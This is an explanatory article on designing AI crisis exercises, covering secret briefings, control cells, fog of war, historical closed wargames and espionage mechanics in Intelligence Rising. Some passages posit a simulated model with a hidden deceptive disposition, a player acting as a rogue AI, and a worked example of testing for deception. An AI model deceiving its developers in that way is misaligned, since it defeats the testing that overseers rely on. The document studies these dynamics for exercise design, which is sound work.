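# Secret information, fog of war and control cells in AI crisis exercises

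## What can be hidden in an AI crisis exercise, and from whom

An AI crisis exercise is a simulation in which people play governments, AI companies, the public and sometimes an AI system, and decide what to do as an emergency unfolds. In one turn, for example, the team playing an AI laboratory might know that its new model failed a safety test last week, while the government team has heard only a vague rumour of trouble at the laboratory. A rival company has stolen some of the laboratory's files, but they are a month old and show no problem with the model. The players representing the public have only a press release. All of these teams must now make decisions about the same model. The organisers wrote all of these accounts, and they also keep a sheet, hidden from every team, that states what the model would really do if it had the chance.

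### The exercise and its players

Most AI crisis exercises are tabletop exercises, discussion-based simulations in which participants play roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, groups them with seminars, workshops and games, and notes that facilitators usually lead the discussion. FEMA lists tabletop exercises and games as separate types, but AI exercises tend to combine the two, so players talk through a crisis and also roll dice to see whether a research project succeeds.

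Players' roles vary a good deal. In Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A session typically takes four to twelve players and about four hours; *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, mentions AI PhD students and leading AI laboratories among the game's users. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described an early version with eight roles: the Chinese president and defence minister, the US president and defense secretary, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Tencent and Alphabet.

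Other designers include a wider range of roles. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs an exercise in which one player is the AI. A participant's account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a dozen people around a conference table, including a US President, one person representing the whole field of AI safety, and the narrator as a rogue AI. The Endgame, which *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* discusses, has about forty players, some of them playing venture capitalists.

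The roles in an exercise determine who can keep a secret from whom. In the Day After AGI exercises by RAND, a US research organisation, all participants play members of the same committee of senior US officials, so a fact that the designer leaves out of the scenario is hidden from all of them. If the developer and a foreign government had their own tables, everyone at one table could know that fact while nobody at another did.

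### Open, closed and double-blind games

The sheet that no team sees records the ground truth, which is what is actually the case in the simulated world. In an open game, all players see the same situation and one another's moves, as in chess. In a closed game, each team sees only what its real counterpart could plausibly know. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the umpire judges what is plausible. Armies have played closed games since the nineteenth century, with the opposing sides in separate rooms.

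A double-blind game is a closed game in which neither side sees the other's position and an umpire sees everything. The handbook of Wargame Developments, a group whose members design and try out unusual wargames, calls this a "back-to-back game". "Double-blind" can mislead anyone who knows the term from drug trials, where the staff who deal with the patients also don't know who is getting the drug. In a game, the umpire has to know everything, because otherwise nobody could tell when the two sides have run into each other.

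A game can be partly closed. Wargame Developments gives the example of a map on which players see every counter but not the fighting strength written underneath. An AI exercise could similarly show everyone how many chips each company owns but hide what its best model can do. One side can also see more than the other. In a Vietnam game from the same handbook, the American players moved their forces openly on a large table, while the Viet Cong players watched that table and moved their own forces on a smaller map out of sight. This would suit a scenario where a model reads its developer's internal messages and the developer sees little of what the model does.

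The control cell is the staff who hold the ground truth, rule on moves and pass information to teams. An umpire is a member of the cell who rules on what a move achieves. In a small exercise, one person does all of this. The largest control cells have hundreds of people across many sites, according to the UK Ministry of Defence.

Sources use different and sometimes conflicting names for these jobs. The ministry has a "control team" under a "game controller" and calls the ruling itself "adjudication". Avin and colleagues have a "facilitator" who rules on everything. In RAND's exercises the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and chairing a meeting in character is a different job from deciding what is true. For very large games, Wargame Developments splits the umpire's work between a combat umpire, who settles the fighting, and a liaison umpire, who carries orders and results between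 a team and the rest of the staff. "White cell" is the easiest term to misread, because many organisations use it for the control cell, while the ministry's lexicon uses it for the players who represent diplomats, humanitarians and international organisations.

### What a designer can hide

The most familiar kind of secret is a fact that one team knows and others do not, such as the laboratory's failed test, the state of its security or its plans for release. A designer can write these facts before the exercise and hand them out on separate briefing sheets.

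Private briefs can also divide a team. Wargame Developments recounts a game about the war council of an invented country, Ruritania, in which each player was privately briefed to secure the leading role in the plan for his own branch of the armed forces. Players withheld information that the council needed, and by the end they wanted agreement so badly that they ignored fatal defects in the plan. A head of research and a chief executive with different briefing sheets could cause similar problems within one AI company.

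A secret action is a move that a team tells only to the control cell, which resolves it without informing the other teams, such as a company starting a hidden training run or a government ordering a theft. Avin and colleagues gave each turn a phase for private actions and another for public ones. They wanted to use the game to explore, among other questions, how actors respond when they suspect others of pursuing advanced research in secret. Secret actions cannot be printed in advance because they arise during play, so the umpire has to record each one, decide whether it works and who notices, and remember it in later turns.

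An exercise can also hide a fact from every human team. One such fact is the model's disposition, meaning what the simulated AI system would do when it has the chance, as opposed to how it behaves when tested. The laboratory holds the test results, which are evidence about the disposition, but no briefing sheet for a human role states the disposition itself. If someone plays the AI, that person may know it. The human teams can't learn it from one another through espionage, negotiation or a frank phone call, because none of them has it. A rival that steals the laboratory's files gets only the laboratory's beliefs about the model, including any mistaken ones.

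### Facts that nobody has decided

Sometimes a player asks whether the model is safe and the umpire does not know either, because nobody has decided. To the players, this looks exactly like a hidden fact. Much of the world was undecided in this way in the unstructured games that Avin and colleagues ran in their first two years. Players took whatever actions they liked, and the outcome depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world works, sometimes with the help of a random number.

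The difference shows once players start to investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer gives the model a one-in-three chance of being deceptive, and that the laboratory can buy a test which catches six in ten deceptive models and wrongly fails one in ten honest ones. If whether the model is deceptive is fixed at the start of each run, thirty runs will have, on average, ten deceptive models and twenty honest ones. The test passes four of the deceptive models and eighteen of the honest ones, so a laboratory with a clean result faces a deceptive model in 4 cases out of 22, or 18 per cent. After a failed test the figure is 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent, so either result gives the laboratory a better estimate than the one in three it started with.

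If the umpire instead leaves open whether the model is deceptive and rolls for it on the last turn at the original odds, the model turns out deceptive one time in three, whatever the test showed. A team that tested carefully is then no better informed than one that skipped the test, though neither can tell. The umpire can fix this by updating the odds after every test, which gives the same chances as settling the fact at the start, but then has to track the odds for each open question while the players wait.

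An undecided fact also leaves the umpire free to choose the answer that makes the better story, or the one that punishes the team he thinks has been reckless. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player", and writing the fact down before play is a simple guard against this. The handbook also warns against scripting events so heavily that players' decisions stop mattering. A designer can heed both warnings by fixing what the model is like and leaving open what happens because of it. Players will still ask questions that no designer foresaw, and the umpire then has to invent an answer and treat it as settled from that moment.

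### Withholding, delay and error

The simplest way to hide a fact is to tell the team nothing about it. The team may then not know there is anything to ask about, so a designer who wants players to struggle with a doubt has to give them some reason to have it, such as the government's rumour in the opening scene.

When information is delayed, the team learns the truth too late for some purpose. In the games of Avin and colleagues, the facilitator could report the results of actions in a "world update" at the start of the next turn, and each turn represented one or two years. News that arrives one turn late is therefore a year or more old, which is a long time in AI development. The rival's month-old files, which were accurate when written, are a milder case.

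Reporting a fact with error is harder to do well. In an intelligence report, the control cell gives a team a partial, delayed or mistaken account of the ground truth. One game that Avin and colleagues describe ended in a simulated 2035 in which several sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that artificial general intelligence existed, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. A president reading that would learn that the system exists but almost nothing about whether it is safe. The wide range at least shows that the sources are unsure. A single source who wrongly said 75 per cent would probably do more damage, because the president would have no cue to look further.

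Error from the control cell also differs from a lie told by another team. The players at the laboratory may choose to leave the failed test out of the press release in the opening scene, and the exercise is run partly to observe such choices. If the control cell wrote the press release, though, the omission shows only what the designer thinks laboratories do.

### Why designers accept the trouble

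All this takes staff, preparation and patience, and Wargame Developments remarks that most wargames neglect hidden movement because it needs an umpire. Hiding information is still worthwhile because a player who knows the answer cannot show how people decide without it. If the organisers give the government team the laboratory's test results, the team may well order a halt to the release. The organisers then learn something about how officials treat a known failure, but not whether officials would act on a rumour, demand the results, or wait for the press to find out, which are the decisions a real government is more likely to face. Asking players to pretend they have not read the results does not solve this, because they can no longer find out what they would have suspected.

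The facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded that, in the real world, people with only public information have a flawed picture of the latest frontier models.

The evidence that hidden information improves exercises comes mostly from the experience of people who run them. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that uncertainty makes players mentally more robust and often leads to unexpected insights, but this is a professional judgement, not a measured effect. Wargame Developments reports that players who cannot see the enemy stop moving figures carelessly about the table and begin to advance from cover to cover. There is firmer research on role-play, though it does not isolate the effect of secrecy. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices forecast conflicts badly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position, while groups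 who took the roles and interacted came much closer to the real decisions. Avin and colleagues also cite experiments in which people given identical data made different forecasts depending on their role. Teams will therefore disagree to some extent even in an open game, and a designer who sees two teams clash over a model should not attribute all of the disagreement to the briefing sheets.

Some players will also suspect the AI whatever the organizers hide, because an invitation to an AI crisis exercise already gives them grounds to. Wargame designers long ago faced a similar problem with historical battles whose outcome everybody knew, and some of them disguised the battle by moving it to another place and time without telling the players. An AI exercise can get a similar effect if the model is sometimes trustworthy, so that automatic suspicion has a downside.

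Secrecy also conflicts with the ministry's advice that outcomes and the reasons for them should be clear and open to scrutiny. A team that loses a turn to sabotage it never detected cannot scrutinise the reason during play. The control cell usually addresses this by revealing what was hidden in a debrief after the game. Avin and colleagues held theirs immediately after play and asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. An open game is enough when the purpose is only to familiarise staff with an existing plan, which FEMA lists as one use of discussion-based exercises, and it needs fewer people and less explanation afterwards.

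## Closed games before AI: Kriegsspiel and Cold War crisis games

Closed games began as training for Prussian staff officers. In the 1820s two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote instructions for manoeuvring troops on a map. General von Müffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff, watched a demonstration in 1824 and recommended the game to the whole army. The UK Ministry of Defence dates modern wargaming from this game, which has kept its German name, Kriegsspiel.

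### A turn of Kriegsspiel

The game needs three rooms, one for the Blue players, one for the Red players and one for the umpire. Each side has a map that shows its own troops and whatever it has found of the enemy's, while the umpire's master map shows everything. A turn goes roughly as follows:

1. Each side writes orders for its troops and sends them to the umpire.
2. The umpire moves both sides' troops on the master map, as far as they could march in the time that the turn represents.
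3. He works out which troops can see each other, allowing for hills, woods and distance.
4. Where troops have met, he applies the rules of combat and records the losses.
5. He tells each side what its own troops could have seen. Each side marks this on its map and writes new orders.

Suppose Blue sends a cavalry patrol up to a ridge, with an infantry brigade marching a mile behind. Beyond the ridge, Red has a battery of guns on the road and two battalions in a wood. The umpire rules that the patrol can see the guns but not the men in the wood, and that Red's gunners can see the patrol but not the brigade. Blue hears of guns on the road with no infantry in sight, and orders the brigade forward to capture them. Red hears of a few horsemen and leaves the guns where they are. On the next turn the brigade runs into two battalions it knew nothing about, and Red finds a brigade where it expected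 a patrol, even though both reports were true and neither side had set a trap.

The combat rules in step 4 were slow to apply. In 1876 the Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois argued for letting the umpire judge the fighting without tables, and this form of the game became known as free Kriegsspiel. According to Wargame Developments, the umpire decides who wins from historical precedent, his own experience and the arguments for each side, although he may still use tables for movement and deployment. Players still sit in separate rooms, write orders and receive restricted reports, so the change does not affect who learns what happened.

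The game became faster, and an umpire could now deal with situations that no rule writer had imagined. The usual complaint is that everything depends on the umpire's whims and that nobody can repeat the game elsewhere. Wargame Developments replies that written rules contain the whims of an author who never saw the situation. That is a fair answer about realism, but it does little to reassure a commander whose attack has failed for reasons that the umpire must keep secret until the debrief. He has to trust the umpire, whereas printed rules would at least let him assume that both sides faced the same table.

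The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* compares rigid rules to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. It also describes a semirigid method, in which umpires combine rules with judgement. The college often uses the free method because games about whole campaigns or national strategy depend more on expert opinion than on fixed rules. The early AI games of Avin and colleagues were also free games, since a facilitator ruled on whatever the players thought of doing.

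### Political games at RAND and MIT

The closest ancestors of AI exercises with separate rooms are the political games of the Cold War, in which teams played governments and exchanged messages instead of moving troops. The idea was older. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959) recounts how politicians, businessmen and propaganda officials joined the German armed forces in yearly games in the 1930s. One dealt with how to handle Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations.

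In the United States, RAND took the lead. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians and social scientists disagreed sharply in the early 1950s as they tried to understand what nuclear weapons meant for war and international politics. The political gamers at first tried to give political and economic factors numerical values. Bloomfield reported that they soon gave this up because they thought it oversimplified the world and confused the assessment of strategies. Without numbers they could not have a table of results, so they had to rely on umpires' judgement.

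*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) described the political gaming technique that RAND's Social Science Division had developed over the previous five years. All the players had spent time in the country whose government they represented, and they knew many members of its ruling groups. Goldhamer and Speier valued the games as a way to teach, find new research problems and test a strategy before it faced real events.

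RAND's games had two teams that did not play. One was a team of umpires, to whom players submitted their moves in writing, and who ruled on whether each move was plausible before anyone could carry it out. The other, which RAND called "nature", introduced new facts, started crises in other parts of the world and livened up slow play. In games with only two or three playing teams, the umpires also spoke for every other country.

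Umpires can reject a move as implausible, and they can be wrong. In 1958 some students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) anticipated a rebellion by French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. Their umpires questioned whether this was plausible, and the rebellion then took place. Hidden information makes such mistakes harder to catch, because a team whose move is rejected cannot tell whether the umpire knows a secret reason it would fail or simply finds it hard to believe.

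Bloomfield helped run a larger game at MIT's Endicott House in the autumn of 1958. Ten teams of senior scholars and officials spent three days on a crisis that began with a coup against the regime in Poland. The building was too small. Players acting as foreign ministers walked in and out of one another's offices and held several negotiations in the time a real minister would have needed to travel to one. Bloomfield concluded that a cramped site makes information travel too fast, as does an overly efficient office for copying and delivering documents, since real leaders often get their news late. Organisers can therefore make a closed game less realistic by delivering information too quickly, even if they never reveal a secret.

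Bloomfield recommended keeping the subject of the crisis from the players until play began, along with any maps or background papers that would reveal it. He wanted the teams to write down their goals, their estimate of the situation and how they expected it to develop as soon as they learned the problem. At the debrief, the organisers can then compare these notes with the ground truth instead of relying on players' memories of what they believed, which may be wrong. Avin and colleagues later held the debrief immediately after play, but Bloomfield was less keen on this because he thought players needed time to come out of their roles, rather as people do after a vivid dream.

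Bloomfield said that preparing a game could occupy a whole group full-time, or one man for a couple of frantic weeks with part-time help. He had evidently done the latter himself. He wanted at least one umpire, and preferably two.

### Three European crises in separate rooms

RAND later tried three ways of separating the teams. Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) described three games about imaginary crises in Europe in the later 1960s, each arranged to correct the faults of the one before. Blue was the United States and Red the Soviet Union. A control cell ran each game and played the remaining countries.

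The first, the North Flank Exercise, took two afternoons and involved 17 people. The Blue and Red teams, with five players each, spent about an hour in isolated rooms planning their next moves. Everyone then met in one room, where both teams revealed their plans and the control cell ruled on what would have happened. The teams then planned in secret again, but each had now seen how the other prepared for a crisis, and Averch and Lavin judged that this distorted the next round of plans. The game also did not allow for proper negotiation.

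In the Central Front Exercise, both teams met on five successive mornings and sent written plans to the control cell. They could also write to each other, including over a simulated hot line, but the cell screened every message and could refuse to deliver it. Teams could make secret moves, including ones they intended to leak, provided they told the cell what they were trying to achieve. A member of the cell sat in each room throughout. He wrote down the arguments for each decision, including views that lost the vote, and answered on behalf of the team's allies.

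Under this arrangement, Blue and Red still planned at the same time for a period that neither could foresee. When the control cell advanced the calendar by more than a short time, players objected to being held to plans that a real government would have revised as news came in. The South Flank Exercise therefore had the teams meet on alternate mornings over two weeks, so that each could respond to the other's last move and look things up between meetings.

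The organisers of the South Flank Exercise also divided Blue against itself. A President and a Secretary of State formed a political section, and a Secretary of Defense and a Chief of Staff formed a military one. The sections could communicate only by letters, which the control cell screened, or in a formal meeting between one member of each, with someone from the cell present. The military section came to feel that its information about Red was filtered twice, by the control cell and by its own political leaders. The political section could not get military facts quickly enough. Averch and Lavin still found this the most satisfying of the three designs, though they wanted a better way for the sections to communicate. An AI exercise could divide a company's safety staff from its executives in the same way, and would probably have the same problems.

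Each game needed three or four people for two to four weeks to write the scenario, gather military data, prepare maps and run the control cell. Five to twelve players joined them for part-day sessions. Averch and Lavin thought this was a moderate effort compared with other research methods. They were much less hopeful about adding teams for more countries, because the control cell would have to decide the order of all the teams' moves, and the number of messages and conferences would multiply.

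### When the control cell knows too much

Letting the control cell play the remaining countries reduced the number of people needed. But the cell knew both sides' plans, so it could hardly decide for Norway or Bulgaria as a government with limited information would. In practice it could only describe the important smaller countries as silent or wavering, and even that influenced the players.

During the South Flank Exercise, Blue learned that one such country had not answered a diplomatic note, drew conclusions from this and acted on them. Red heard that the same country's loyalty was wavering and told the control cell that Red was willing to accept Blue's terms. This would have ended the crisis, so the cell changed the country's behaviour to keep the game going. Averch and Lavin admitted that both teams' conclusions were wrong only because of what the cell did afterwards. If the organisers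 had decided the country's loyalty before play, the teams could have been right or wrong about an established fact, though the exercise might have finished early.

Averch and Lavin proposed two ways round this. When a smaller country becomes important, the control cell can assign it to a new player, who receives only the information its government would have. Alternatively, the cell can give the facts to a specialist on the country and follow the specialist's judgement. The first option would suit an AI exercise in which, say, a chip supplier starts in the background and later becomes important.

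The separate rooms also seem to have made the crises more violent. Real governments have ambassadors, private conversations and agents they can disown, but RAND's teams had only formal messages sent through the control cell. A team that received a note had little chance to explore what it meant, and tended to take a note without a military move as a sign of weakness. Players therefore backed their notes with military moves, and the other side took firmer moves as a sign of greater readiness to go further. Blue usually began with small steps, found that Red matched each one, and then took a much larger step without testing Red's intentions again.

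It is hard to say how much of this came from putting the teams in separate rooms. All three games took place in Europe, where both governments had much prestige at stake and the United States was at a local military disadvantage. Averch and Lavin thought that a real crisis might well escalate more slowly than the games did, but they left open whether it would stop at a lower level. They also cited President Kennedy's remark, after the Cuban missile crisis, that the two governments had been badly out of touch, which shows that nations misread each other outside games too.

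A designer can hide Red's plans from Blue and still let the two teams talk. Averch and Lavin suggested letting members of both teams confer directly while someone from the control cell listened, which would leave each side's secrets intact. If teams playing two AI companies in separate rooms race to release a dangerous model, the organisers should check whether the players could have contacted each other before drawing conclusions from the result.

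### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Joint War Games Agency, an office of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, ran the SIGMA games on Vietnam. According to the Hoover Institution, the first SIGMA game of 1964 had three teams. Blue represented the United States and South Vietnam, Red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow represented communist China. The teams set out their political and military actions in written messages. A control team of experts assessed the moves, updated the scenario and started the next round. The second game that year had no Chinese team.

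The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers a game played from 6 to 9 April 1964, with free adjudication and about fifteen players on each team. The teams made only two moves. This is a severe limit for a closed game, because a team that learns something from the first round has only one chance to act on it, and may never find out that a belief is mistaken. The agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* records three moves in the following year's game, which ran from 26 to 30 July.

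Some of the players were very senior. In *War Games*, a CIA letter to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Helms (1964) wrote that the agency's director, John McCone, expected to join the "Blue Senior Policy Team", while other CIA staff would serve on other teams. The 1965 game drew on lower ranks, from lieutenant colonel to major general, and their civilian equivalents. The agency normally held games for senior officials three or four times a year. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* describes the SIGMA series as remarkably influential for many of its players, including McCone. This is evidence that such games can affect powerful people, but it does not show that separate rooms were the reason.

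The organisers of the 1966 game published a fact book before play. According to the *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, they put the initial scenarios, the teams' messages and the scenario updates in a second volume, and transcripts of the discussions held after play in a third. Such a record is useful after any closed game because it lets the staff reconstruct what a team had been told when it made a decision.

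### Briefings, liaison umpires and levels of information

Most of the secrets in these games relied on a few simple devices, which later handbooks define. A hidden briefing is a private sheet for one player, like those that divided the Ruritanian war council. Wargame Developments explains that in such games everybody also receives the same general briefing, so that the players have enough in common to hold a meeting. The private sheet might list troops or money the player controls, which he can conceal or use to bargain.

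A briefing can hide a player's own character type from them. In a game about a provincial revolutionary committee in China in 1927, each role represented one of the types of revolutionary in Mao's military writings. The organisers gave players skills, power bases and opinions but did not tell them their type. Organisers could likewise give someone playing an AI system instructions that push the system towards some behaviour without labelling it "deceptive" or "honest".

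A liaison umpire connects each team to the rest of the control cell. Wargame Developments considers a good one invaluable and warns that a bad one can ruin the game for a whole headquarters. The RAND staff member who sat in each room did a similar job and also took notes. A 1912 article quoted by the Naval War College had already prescribed an umpire, a recorder and an assistant umpire for each side. A liaison umpire who does not know the other team's secrets cannot let them slip, but he may also fail to notice that a vague order depends on one of them.

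The Naval War College uses the term "level of information sharing" for how designers divide facts between the sides and the umpires. It gives the weather and foreign governments' responses to the players' actions as examples of facts that only the umpires know. In an AI exercise, a simulated model's disposition would be another. The college also lists room guards among the people a game may need to keep its information secret.

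### What a commander does not know

Separate rooms hide the opponent, but a real commander is uncertain about much more. *Simulating the Fog of War* (Setear, 1989) lists four sources of uncertainty in war: the enemy, the natural environment, one's own forces, and the underlying laws of war. Setear used "laws of war" to mean the relationships between weapons, people, space and time that determine who wins a battle, not treaties such as the Geneva Conventions.

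Setear, writing for hobby players, complained that commercial wargames removed nearly all of this uncertainty. A player could see the terrain, the strength and position of every enemy unit, and the exact odds of an attack. He also knew his opponent's goals, because both had read the same victory conditions. Setear partly blamed the customers, because competitive players disliked losing control to chance and amateur historians wanted to follow the battle as it had happened.

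Setear considered a refereed double-blind game an effective but cumbersome way to create uncertainty about the enemy. It requires three sets of maps and pieces, somebody to carry moves back and forth, and a third person to learn the game and then watch the others play. He had refereed one himself, about a NATO division. The division's commander kept finding general signs of Soviet troops but couldn't tell which sector they were in until a battalion of tanks arrived unexpectedly at his headquarters. A simpler method is to move the pieces face down, with a few dummies among them. Setear thought this could be as tense as a refereed game.

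None of these methods conceals what the enemy wants. Setear suggested that players secretly roll dice for their goals at the start, or choose from a list of equally difficult goals. The RAND teams faced a similar uncertainty without such a rule. Red never recognised that Blue would accept only a return to the situation before the crisis, which helped keep both sides escalating.

Putting players in separate rooms does not make them uncertain about the environment if both rooms have the same accurate map. Setear proposed starting with a blank map and a booklet that lists the terrain of each space, which a player may consult only when his troops get there. Wargame Developments mentions a game about Viking raids in which each captain had a hand-drawn map showing only the parts of the coast he knew. A die roll is enough to make the weather uncertain. In one series of games that Setear criticised,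 the seasons changed on a fixed schedule, so the German player could spend the last turn of good weather digging in, whereas a real commander would have had to gamble on whether the weather would hold for another week.

Players in a closed game usually know their own forces perfectly, unless the organisers split a side as RAND split Blue. Setear's favourite remedy was the "untried unit", a piece with a question mark on one side and its strength on the other. Nobody turns it over until it fights, so neither player knows its strength before then. *Panzergruppe Guderian*, a game about the German invasion of the Soviet Union, used such pieces for Soviet units of unpredictable quality. They are a good model for the position of an AI company that has built a system but does not know its disposition. Setear also wanted games to include subordinates who disobeyed or were incompetent, which he found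 they rarely did.

Setear thought that designers had almost completely neglected uncertainty about the laws of war, such as how deadly a weapon will prove in combat. Nobody knew how deadly the rifled musket would be before the American Civil War, or the machine gun before the First World War, although armies had tested both. But a wargamer can look up the effect of every weapon before moving. Setear proposed printing several different tables of results and having a referee choose one in secret, or giving each side a different rule for, say, the value of air support, without telling the opponent which. He observed that people's first attempt at a complicated game may be the most realistic, because they don't yet understand the rules.

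### A false certainty that both rooms share

Two teams can be completely hidden from each other and still make the same mistake about how the world works. In Kriegsspiel with rigid rules, Blue and Red plan around the same casualty table. If the table underrates a new rifle, both sides will attack too boldly and do better in the game than they would in battle. Free Kriegsspiel replaces the table with the judgment of an umpire, who has probably served in the same army as the players and may well share their assumptions about rifles.

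In a 1950 speech that the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, Admiral Nimitz said that US Navy officers had played out the war with Japan so often before the Second World War, and in so many ways, that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks near its end. He meant this as praise, and it is impressive if true. But Americans had also played the Japanese side, so neither side was likely to propose a tactic that no American officer had imagined.

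RAND had the same difficulty with the Soviet Union. Averch and Lavin conceded that their Red teams could not usually reproduce the values and interests of Soviet leaders, and suggested recruiting specialists on the country. Bloomfield doubted that Americans, however well they acted, would react like people from a very different culture. Red's players may therefore think like Blue's even when they plan in a separate room where Blue can't hear them.

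Sometimes the control cell disagrees with the players about how the simulated world works, which at least exposes an assumption. After the 1966 SIGMA game, according to War on the Rocks, the control staff argued that public opinion might play a larger part in the United States than the American team had allowed for. If the staff had shared the team's view, nobody would have had a reason to raise the issue.

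In an AI exercise, the equivalent of a casualty table might be a rule for how much buying more chips speeds up a company's research. Following Setear, the control cell could write three versions before play. Doubling the chips might halve the time to the next model, shorten it by a quarter, or hardly help. The cell would draw one version in secret and apply it to everyone. Each company would have to learn the rule from its own results, and a rival might try to steal those results to save money.

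The same designers would still produce all three versions, with whatever blind spots they have. Bloomfield suggested running the same problem in several games at once and comparing the outcomes. If a different control cell ran each game, a large difference between the results could point to an assumption that only some of the cells had made, but the comparison would not reveal an assumption they all shared.

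## Intelligence Rising: secret actions and espionage between teams

The teams in Intelligence Rising race to build advanced AI, and they often try to steal one another's research. There are usually four teams of two or three people, playing for example the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, and a facilitator acts as umpire. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mainly a teaching game. But players can attempt almost anything, so the designers also use it to explore how an AI race might go.

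### One turn of the game

Each round represents two years, according to CSER. The slides that introduce players to the online version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow about half an hour for a round and four to six rounds for a game. A round goes roughly as follows:

1. Each team agrees on a strategy in its own headquarters and negotiates with the others.
2. It chooses two policy actions, such as passing a law, moving warships, recruiting researchers or hacking a rival. One of the two may be secret.
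3. It assigns all its "AI talent", a stock of points that stands for researchers, to projects on a chart of technologies. It can do this in secret too.
4. All the teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen.
5. The facilitator resolves the moves together, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain, and deals with the secret ones in private.
6. The facilitator announces the public results and describes how the world has changed.

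Suppose Alphabet announces a partnership with the US government on safety research and secretly tries to hire Tencent's best people. Alphabet also puts three points of talent into a new language model, which everyone can see, and two into a hidden project. China publicly proposes a treaty and secretly hacks Alphabet to copy whatever it finds. The dice rolls for China's theft and Alphabet's hidden project both succeed. Since both happened in the same two years, the facilitator has to decide whether China got in before or after the project was finished. The facilitator tells China the answer privately and tells everyone else only about the partnership, the language model and the treaty proposal.

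Because a government can take only two actions in two years, using one on a theft leaves one for regulation, diplomacy and everything else it might do.

The limit also lets teams infer a little about each other's secret moves. Since every team has two actions and must make at least one of them public, a team that announces only one has probably done something in secret, and its rivals can work this out without spying. They can detect hidden research in the same way. If the other teams know that Alphabet has five points of talent and can see only three at work, they know it is hiding something. *AGI development role playing game*, a player's write-up of a variant, gives a rule that avoids part of this problem. Each group may tell the organisers about one private action per round and announce up to two public ones, so a group that announces two may or may not have made a secret move as well.

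### From the tabletop game to the online version

The first structured version came out of a five-day workshop in Oxford in the late summer of 2019. It introduced the chart of technologies, the allocation of talent and the limit of two policy actions. Teams could keep either their policy actions or their research secret, and the requirement that one action be public came later. In the form Avin and colleagues described in 2020, the facilitator rolled one die for each point of talent on a project, so a company could improve its chances by concentrating its researchers on one project.

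Because of the pandemic, the designers began testing an online version in April 2020. Players met on Discord, a chat and voice service, and the game materials moved to Google Slides. The designers reduced the chart of technologies to two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. They also added "concerns", harmful side effects of AI products that players could try to reduce. When in-person games resumed in 2022, players used laptops or phones to view the same materials.

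Formal conditions for winning and losing probably changed how teams used secrecy more than any of this. Under the online rules, a team wins if its score for military strength, influence, cyber power or budget stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops a "transformative" technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops such a technology without enough safety work. A team close to winning has good reason to hide its progress, because the others have a turn in which to stop it.

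### What cyber power does

Cyber power is a score for a team's ability to break into other teams' computers and defend its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list it among the features of the first structured version, although the 2020 paper does not describe such a score. Players can raise it by using an action or by developing certain technologies, such as software that finds security holes automatically. They can also gain it through an apparently unrelated move. In an example from the study, China nationalises the technology company Baidu, and the cyber power it gains gives it a decisive advantage.

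A team's cyber power score has three competing uses: the team can attack with it, defend with it, or accumulate it in the hope of winning outright. Early in the game, teams mostly use it to steal or sabotage research. Later it can decide who wins, particularly when one alliance has the most cyber power and the other has the best AI, a split the facilitators found surprisingly common. Governments and companies sometimes used an action to pool their defences, but a thief could still get through with a good roll.

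According to the slides, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and counts each 5 or 6 as a success. The difficulty of a theft depends on how many dice the thief gets and how many successes the facilitator requires. With three dice, a team has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − (2/3)³) and about a 26 per cent chance of at least two. Either requirement would be a reasonable ruling on a free-form plan to hack a well-defended laboratory, but a facilitator who consistently required one success would see far more theft than one who required two.

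The facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military strength. They suggested this might be because armies grow in public, whereas a team can often increase its cyber power through private actions. Players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than using force.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The study covers almost 200 hours of play across 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games took place at conferences and had 20 to 60 participants each. The rest had between 4 and 20, usually 8 to 12. At least 39 of the games included some people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

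Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams used cyber power widely for espionage. It was most often decisive when it let a team copy a rival's research secrets, which the researchers compare to model weights. Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model, so anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it.

Both governments and companies stole, though governments did so more often. Not all theft involved hacking. In one example, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI firms to reveal secret research. Most teams in most games acted underhandedly in private while publicly criticising other teams' unethical behaviour. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. The facilitators thought this was a reason to audit laboratories rigorously, but players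 rarely prioritised audits.

Treaties gave teams another occasion for secrecy. Players agreed to slow down or share the development of AI in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it was complying. The more effort the players had put into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated anyway. Although the players had negotiated the treaty openly, each had to guess whether the others intended to comply.

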